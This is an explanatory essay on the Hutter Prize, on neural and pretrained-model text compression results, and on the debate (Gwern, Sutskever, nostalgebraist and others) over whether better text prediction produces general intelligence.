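Hutter notes that any method that trains on a whole dataset at once can be converted to this form by retraining from scratch each time the amount of text seen doubles. If training time is proportional to the length of the text, all the rounds together take about twice as long as the last one.

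The decompressor has to repeat the learning exactly, so a tiny difference in rounding would change the probabilities and garble everything that follows. For *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission to the prize, the builder had to check that two approximate arithmetic instructions give identical results on different generations of processor. Repeating the learning also means that decompression takes about as long as compression. In Mahoney's tests, nncp needed 67 hours to compress enwik9 and 66 to restore it, while the conventional compressor xz took 98 minutes to compress the file and 20 seconds to restore it.

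The programmer Fabrice Bellard wrote nncp, which uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Version 2 had 56 million parameters (learned weights) and beat cmix on enwik9 using a single graphics card. The program accounts for only 0.63 MB of the current version's 107.3 MB total.

On enwik8, the smaller of the two contest files, nncp compresses the text to 14.9 MB and the older cmix compresses it to 14.6 MB. On enwik9, which has ten times as much text, nncp is ahead by about 1%, because its Transformer gains more from additional text.

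Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, combined online learning with a small stored model. He first trained a 34-million-parameter model offline and compressed it to 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. The program copies that model's two trained layers to fill twelve, which then learn independently as it reads the file. Storing the final network's 163 million parameters at two bytes each would take 326 MB, three times the size of the whole result. By the break-even formula, the 4.33 MB model had to save at least 0.035 bits per byte.

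Tufazip ran for a week on two B200s, which are among the most powerful AI processors on sale. That allows many thousands of times the arithmetic that a prize entrant may use, yet the compressed file is only 5% smaller than the 2024 record. Part of the reason must be that an online learner trains only on the file it is compressing. Many facts in an encyclopedia appear only once or twice, and extra hardware cannot help a network predict a date that has not yet appeared in the file.

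Jack Rae, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied the same accounting to full-sized language models in a 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*. Developers mostly show a model each passage once, and they measure the loss on it before the weights change. Adding up those losses over the training run gives the length of a code for the training text. The receiver also needs the training program, which might be a megabyte. For LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, Rae estimated that the training text would shrink about fourteenfold. The prize record at that time was a little under ninefold. However, the prize used different text, and LLaMA had read some of its sources more than once.

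Rae's sum does not include the size of the network, so it does not penalise scaling, and a larger model that learns faster gets a smaller total. Recovering the text takes a long time, however, because it requires repeating the whole training run on thousands of processors. Rae thus answers the complaint that large models compress only by hiding the data in their weights, but such models remain ineligible for the prize. Its size rule excludes stored weights, and its hardware limit excludes online training on that scale.

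### Results with the weights left out

Delétang and colleagues ran the best-known test of pretrained models in 2023. They used DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, to supply probabilities to an arithmetic coder, which reduced enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size. When they included the model's weights, at two bytes each, the total was 14,008% of the original, or about 140 GB to store a 1 GB file. They also trained small Transformers and found that increasing the model's size beyond a certain point made the total including weights worse, and that this point was higher for larger datasets.

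Chinchilla uses about 0.14 bits per byte less than the July 2026 prize record. By the break-even formula, this saving would offset the model's 140 GB of weights after about 8 terabytes of text, if both rates held at that length. Developers trained models of that generation on roughly that much text.

*LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reported about 0.71 bits per character with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. That figure is for part of text8, a version of the Wikipedia file reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, so it is not comparable with figures for enwik8 or enwik9.

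Free weights do not guarantee a small file. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a pretrained model with 169 million parameters, and its enwik9 output is 26% larger than nncp's total even though the weights are not counted. How the comparison comes out depends on the length of the text:

| Text | ts_zip (bits per byte) | cmix (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice in Wonderland*, 152 kB | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| enwik8, 100 MB | 1.11 | 1.17 |
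| enwik9, 1 GB | 1.08 | 0.86 |

The pretrained model predicts English well from the first line and hardly improves after that. Cmix starts with almost nothing, but over a gigabyte of Wikipedia it learns to predict Wikipedia better than a small general model does. The prize programs therefore do well against small language models partly because the file is long and uniform.

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines the two approaches by adding small predictors that learn from the file during compression to a pretrained model with 135 million parameters. One of these predictors corrects the language model's errors on the current document by gradient descent, much as the mixer in PAQ adjusts its weights. *Nacrith* also improves compression by using a more precise coder. A coder that divides probability into 2¹⁶ steps wastes some of it, because it has to reserve at least one step for every token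 in the vocabulary, however unlikely. Moving to 2²⁴ steps removed about three quarters of this waste.

Tacconelli reports that *Nacrith* compresses enwik8 to 11.7 MB, or 0.939 bits per byte, which is 15% less than ts_zip and 20% less than cmix. But *Nacrith* also needs about 500 MB of weights, and counting them would make the total five times the size of the original file. With the weights included, its total would drop below cmix's only after about 17 GB of similar text, and probably later, because cmix would keep learning as it compressed.

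A raw compression rate also leaves out running time. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues found that language models compressed Wikipedia text more than twice as well as traditional methods but were orders of magnitude slower, and they complained that recent papers had conveniently omitted the timings.

### Text the model has already read

Wikipedia is a standard part of the training data for language models, so most pretrained models have seen some version of the articles in enwik9. A low rate could therefore come partly from memorisation. This would not matter under the prize's rules, which count the bytes a program uses to store memorised text. If a model's weights are not counted, memorisation can lower the rate without adding to the measured size.

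Hutter refuses to score entries on a separate test set mainly because copies of test passages turn up elsewhere online, contestants tune their programs to the test, and a secret set may leak without anyone being able to prove it. A huge network might also have trained on all of Wikipedia. He suspects that problems like these make some large networks appear to beat the prize programs when they don't.

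Chinchilla cannot have memorised the whole file word for word, because its rate would then have been close to zero instead of 0.66 bits per byte. Weaker forms of memorisation are harder to rule out. A model trained on ten later versions of an article can easily predict the names and dates in the 2006 version, and the rate alone does not show how much of the compression comes from that.

To test whether the model's gains came from memorisation, Tacconelli compressed one document published after its training cutoff. The document took 0.723 bits per byte, and Tacconelli concludes that memorisation does not explain the gains. The result shows that a small pretrained model can compress text it has not seen to well below one bit per byte, but it is weak evidence of how much memory helps on Wikipedia. One document is a small sample, and it took fewer bits per byte than enwik8, which the model had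 probably read in part, so the two texts must differ a good deal in how predictable they are.

### Whether the limits are worth keeping

Hutter defends the hardware limits partly because of what entrants would otherwise spend. If 10,000 people considered entering and half of them had to spend 100 euros on more memory, they would spend 500,000 euros in total. That is as much as the entire prize fund, and the contest would mostly benefit memory chip makers. He also wants to reward ideas over spending. With unlimited computing power, one could in principle find the best compression of enwik9 by running every possible program in turn, without learning anything about intelligence.

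Penalising slow programs would be a softer rule than excluding them. Hutter considered the penalty that theory suggests, one bit for each doubling of running time. The penalty for a program that takes 30 days would be only 21 bits (less than three bytes) more than for one that takes a second, which is too little to deter anyone.

His case depends on the claim that 100 hours will reveal an algorithmic advance as well as 10,000 hours would. Gwern thinks the contest went wrong here. He calls the size rule elegant and the theory sound, but argues that modern AI improves through huge models, huge training sets and specialised hardware, nearly all of which the prize's rules exclude. He sees almost no influence on mainstream AI after twenty years of the contest. The winners remind him of the demo scene, where programmers compete to produce striking effects with very small programs, and he suggests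 that the contest's most lasting contribution may be two convenient test files.

The benchmark results give Gwern some support. nncp and cmix rank in opposite orders on the two files, which suggests that the benefit of a good idea can depend on scale. A researcher with only the smaller file and an ordinary processor would have had reason to drop the Transformer, which turned out to be the most productive idea in the field.

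The results from 2026 support his argument less well. He takes nncp's rise to the top of Mahoney's benchmark as a sign of what happens when the constraints are relaxed. Since then, hybrids have overtaken the pure networks there, and a program running on one core has beaten a Transformer running on two B200s. Better algorithms could still improve compression a good deal when the text was a gigabyte long and the weights counted toward the compressed size. There is still little evidence for the stronger claim that such gains carry over to large models.

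### A contest on text that does not exist yet

Gwern doubts that a smaller penalty for size would fix the prize and proposes replacing it. Entrants would train on a public snapshot of Wikipedia and then submit a frozen system. The organisers would run it on specified hardware, perhaps monthly, to predict the edits made to each article since the submission, after filtering out vandalism and edit wars. The system could not have stored edits that did not exist when it was submitted, so its weights could be any size. He also thinks this task is more interesting, because forecasting next year's edits well requires some sense of which facts will go out of date.

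The second part of the design lets each entrant build on the current champion. Along with the text, the system would receive the champion's probability for each token, and its score would be the number of bits it saves beyond them:

score = Σ log₂ (p_entrant / p_champion)

If the champion gave the next word a probability of 1/8, the entrant gains one bit by giving it 1/4 and loses one bit by giving it 1/16. An entrant that only makes the same predictions as the champion gains zero bits, even if its model is larger.

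This would bring the contest much closer to the way language models develop, but it would sacrifice some things Hutter wanted to protect. The proposal limits the computing power for prediction but not for training, so a company with a large budget could still buy an advantage wherever a bigger model corrects the champion's mistakes. Future text is also imperfect as a test, because editors paste in sentences from older sources and some now write with the help of language models, whose phrasing a similar model could predict unusually easily. And each round would use different text, so nobody could directly compare scores from ten years apart, as they can with enwik9.

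## Does better text prediction lead to general intelligence?

Large language models predict text better than any program that has won the Hutter Prize, but whether better prediction makes them generally intelligent is a separate question. Gwern gave the best-known argument that it does in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He called it the pretraining thesis, after the stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

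### The pretraining thesis

The argument runs in four steps.

1. People rely on logic, cause and effect, history and guesses about other minds when they write, so all of these leave regularities in text.
2. A model in training learns the easy regularities first, such as spelling.
3. Once it has used those up, it can only lower its loss by learning the hard ones, which take generalisation and reasoning.
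4. If a model could predict every text as well as a person can, it could replace a person in any written job, and it would be hard to deny that it understands.

Gwern illustrates the second and third steps with a ladder of losses.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing (it guesses bytes at random) |
| about 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
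| under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Gwern's figure for people |

Gwern says the numbers are rough and come from watching small networks learn to predict characters. The human figure is the least certain. It is near the bottom of Shannon's range, while the largest experiment with people put the upper bound at 1.2 to 1.4 bits per character. Gwern asks what accounts for the gap of 0.4 bits or more between models and people, but that gap may be much smaller than he thought.

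The third step requires an explanation of why a network would learn to reason when it could memorise. Gwern uses the example of arithmetic. A network can store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so it memorises early in training. But the table of sums has to grow as the network is trained on more of them, while the method stays the same size. With enough varied text, the method becomes the more compact way to predict. If there is too little text or the network is too small, it is still memorising when training ends.

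Gwern describes the value of the hard regularities with the phrase "the last bits are deepest". In his example sentence, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has learned nothing about names and gender gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each, so encoding the choice takes one bit. With a model that connects Janelle with "she", it takes almost none. The sentence has 73 characters, so the saving is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun at once. Rarer mistakes affect the average even less. If a model fails to account for a character's death, and this adds three bits once every 30,000 characters, its loss rises by only 0.0001 bits per character.

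Closing a small remaining gap in loss could therefore require most of what people mean by intelligence. But training does little to correct an error that hardly raises the loss. Gwern acknowledges this in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), writing that a model memorises an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss a great deal and reasoning helps only occasionally.

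### Why GPT-3 persuaded Gwern

Gwern had long found the thesis logically sound but unconvincing, like a magic trick. AIXI also solves AI in theory, but not in practice. He thought training might need more text than exists, or networks many orders of magnitude larger. The networks might also be unable to learn abstraction, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

Two results from GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. He had expected returns from scaling to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but at GPT-3's 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, the loss was still falling along the curve that OpenAI had forecast. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

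The essay states that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. This appears to mix two units. Gwern got the first figure from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, and log₂ 10 is 3.32 bits per token. He got the second from OpenAI's scaling formula,

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the computing power used in training, 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. Machine-learning software often computes loss with natural logarithms, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), and that would make the answer 1.73 nats, or 2.50 bits. The loss then fell by a quarter.

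The formula supports this reading. Halving the loss requires multiplying the computing power by 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million, while cutting the loss by a quarter requires a factor of about 400. A model with 117 times as many parameters could plausibly have used a few hundred times as much computing power, but not two million times as much.

If anything, the correction helps Gwern's argument, since it means a smaller fall in loss brought the new abilities. He projected that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would reach a loss of 1.24. That figure and the one for GPT-3 both come from the formula, so the 28% fall between them is the same in any unit. With the correction, this projected fall is slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, not smaller as the essay presents it.

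The loss also fell unevenly across kinds of text. On the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark, Gwern lists a perplexity of 35.7 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3, which works out to a 16% fall in loss. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, perplexity went from 8.6 to 3.0, a 49% fall in loss. LAMBADA includes only passages for which two people had independently guessed the word. Of these two tests, GPT-3 improved more on the one where a reader could work out the answer from context.

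### Sutskever's argument from compressing two files together

Ilya Sutskever reached a similar conclusion from a different question. In August 2023 he gave a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which the notes *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization* set out with its formulas. He began with supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answers. There, a short proof guarantees success. If F is the set of models that training could produce and S is the set of training examples, the probability that any model's error on new examples exceeds its training error by more than t is at most

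|F| · e^(−|S|t²).

A model with b bits of parameters is one of 2^b possible models, so the bound becomes tiny once the examples far outnumber the bits. This assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which pretraining doesn't guarantee. Developers train a model to predict text but want it to answer questions or translate, and the proof doesn't connect prediction to those tasks.

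Sutskever's connection is compression. Let X be a large body of unlabelled text and Y the data for a task. A good compressor C that processes them together should do at least as well as it does on each alone:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

Suppose Y is a set of translated sentences that compresses to 1,000 bits on its own, but to 600 bits after the compressor has processed a library of English and French books. The 400 bits saved measure the structure that the library and Y share. That structure helps the compressor with translation, although nobody labelled the books.

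The ideal is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can consult X. No other compressor can get much more out of X, because the shortest program could always include that compressor and run it:

K(Y|X) ≤ C(Y|X) + K(C) + a constant

Another theorem gives K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), apart from a small logarithmic term, so an ideal compressor can process both files as one. Developers do something similar when they train a model on all their data. A neural network is a circuit, a kind of small computer, so Sutskever describes gradient descent as a search for programs that compress the data. Larger networks can contain more programs and should come closer to the ideal compressor.

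He conceded that one can explain GPT models' behaviour without this theory, as continuing patterns in internet text. He therefore pointed to iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI project that trained a similar network to predict the next pixel of an image. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity. The better a network predicted pixels, the better the classifier recognised what was in the pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, iGPT nearly matched the best unsupervised methods of the time.

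In the transcript *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever dates these ideas to work at OpenAI in 2016. A book chapter published by Manning describes an early result he has cited to support them. In 2017, he and other OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. They had not trained the network to detect sentiment, but angry and happy customers choose different words, so tracking sentiment helps with prediction.

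Compression was only part of OpenAI's early thinking. Gwern quotes Sutskever as saying that neural networks had lacked a lot of supervised (labelled) data, a lot of computing power, and the conviction that the combination would work. Someone could believe in scaling with labelled data alone, but the compression argument gave a reason to think that labels might be unnecessary.

The analogy with Kolmogorov complexity is inexact in at least two ways. Sutskever discussed the first in answer to a question. The ideal compressor considers every program afresh, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network a little at a time. What the network learns early tends to persist, so the order of the training data matters. He called gradient descent a weak search and said the analogy clearly does not apply everywhere.

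Second, little follows from the guarantee for compressors that fall even slightly short of the ideal. Suppose a network wastes 0.01 bits per token on a trillion tokens. It wastes ten billion bits in all, and the theorem does not restrict where. The answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions contain at most 1,000 bits, so the network could be nearly ideal overall and still do no better than chance on all of them. Only experiments can settle whether real networks carry over what they learn from text to other tasks.

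### How closely compression tracks test scores

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question. They measured how well 31 public language models from different organisations compressed web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They chose the newest text available, from June to October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They gave every model the same amount of context and compared its bits per character with its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

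The correlation between average compression and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean the points fell on a perfect straight line. Within each of the three areas, it was about −0.95. A line through the points predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points.

This is strong evidence that compression and ability go together, but weaker evidence that compression produces ability, because larger models with more training data tend to do better on both. The researchers also tested only well-trained models that had no further training after pretraining. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, so compression of one kind of text is a poor measure of general ability.

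Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding part with newer models and at first found no clear relationship. They suspected that the tests were partly measuring whether a model put its answer in the expected format, so they briefly trained every model further on up to 4,995 examples, enough to fix the format. This reduced the number of empty answers from one small model, StarCoder2-3B, from 136 to one on a benchmark. They also tested more programming languages and more types of task, and used code posted to GitHub after the models' training data ended.

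The correlation was then −0.956, but between bits per character and the *logarithm* of the score. On such a curve, each equal reduction in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If one reduction takes a model from 20% to 30%, the next reduction of the same size takes it to 45%. This is roughly what we would expect from Gwern's claim about the last bits. However, the researchers chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, and the pattern has to break down as scores approach 100%.

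*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) raises a newer objection. It separates the bits a model uses for format from the bits it uses to choose the correct continuation over plausible wrong ones. Most of the variation in compression among models that split text into tokens differently came from format. The paper conjectures that compression is a good proxy for intelligence only when a model is already close to the true distribution of text. Gwern could accept this conjecture, because his thesis is about the bits that remain after a model has learned everything easy.

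### Human-level loss arrived early

The fourth step of the pretraining thesis uses human performance at prediction as its target. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) tested people and language models on the same task, and the models did better. Language models had passed people at prediction while they were still well behind them at much else.

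The likely reason a model can have a lower loss than people and still reason less well is that loss is an average over all the text. A model trained on billions of words predicts stock phrases, rare names and common layouts better than any person does. It can save enough bits there to make up for the few places where a person would predict better by reasoning. People are also unpractised at turning what they understand into probabilities, so their loss understates what they know.

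Gwern's wording allows for this, since he requires a model to predict as well as a person on *every* string, and an average can't show that a model does. But the result undermines his forecast. From sparse benchmarks, he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the prediction error of a person, and he calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, an extrapolation he himself called irresponsible.

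### What the next fall in loss will bring

The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021) agreed that loss would keep falling with scale, possibly to the true entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor would have most human abilities. It rejected the conclusion people drew from this, because these points don't show how much smarter a model gets from the next tenfold increase in computing power. If most of the important abilities appear only with the last small reductions in loss, developers could scale up models for decades and gain very little.

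Gwern answered that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist doubted that the tests showed this. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. A larger model may also be better at guessing which task the prompt is for, which raises its score even if it is no better at the task itself. nostalgebraist expected larger models to be more reliable, but not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

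That forecast was wrong, since later systems solve problems far beyond GPT-2's abilities. But the logical point still holds, because people learned from experience that the next improvements in text prediction were valuable, and the theory had not predicted this.

The theory also does not predict which abilities will appear. Gwern wrote in the essay that he did not know what a further 30% fall in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. By December 2020, almost no researcher had been willing to predict what models of particular sizes would be able to do.

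*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that good statistical generalisation does not explain some of the most useful qualities of language models, and points out that models with practically identical test loss can behave in markedly different ways. One reason is that loss weights each situation by how often it occurs. If one kind of prompt accounts for a millionth of all tokens, a model that wastes 20 bits on each of those tokens adds only 0.00002 bits per token to its average loss, even though a user who sends only such prompts would find the model useless.

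### Training that text loss does not measure

Pretraining is also no longer the only source of a model's abilities. Developers then train models on examples of good answers, and later with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. This changes the goal, because the most probable continuation is often not the best one. As nostalgebraist notes, much of language modelling is working out which mistakes a given writer would make.

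Suppose pupils get a certain sum wrong 30% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. The best predictor of their homework gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 is better at arithmetic, but its average loss is 2.0 bits, more than twice as high. Huang and colleagues left models with later training out of their main comparison for a similar reason. Such models no longer predict arbitrary text, so how well they compress it is a poor measure of their ability.

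A defender of the pretraining thesis can reply that later training mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Huang and colleagues describe this as a common belief, and the coding retest gives it some support. Training on just a few thousand examples, similar to material the models had already been trained on, noticeably changed their scores.

But bringing out existing knowledge cannot explain every gain. Gwern estimates that a Go program like AlphaGo gains several hundred Elo points (the unit of players' ratings) if it uses copies of the same network to search ahead, although the network predicts no better than before. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he also reports striking gains from having language models write out their reasoning and from training them on their own best outputs. He added in 2025 that he still saw no end to those gains. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026)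 makes the same observation about models that use tools, receive feedback and act over many turns. They can do far more than the bare model, which is all that the usual compression tests measure. The paper proposes measuring the compression of the whole system, which keeps the link between compression and intelligence but gives up text loss as the measure.

Sutskever has since become more cautious about what scaling has achieved. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. This is consistent with his 2023 theory, in which an ideal compressor would extract everything useful from its data, but gradient descent is only a weak search for one.
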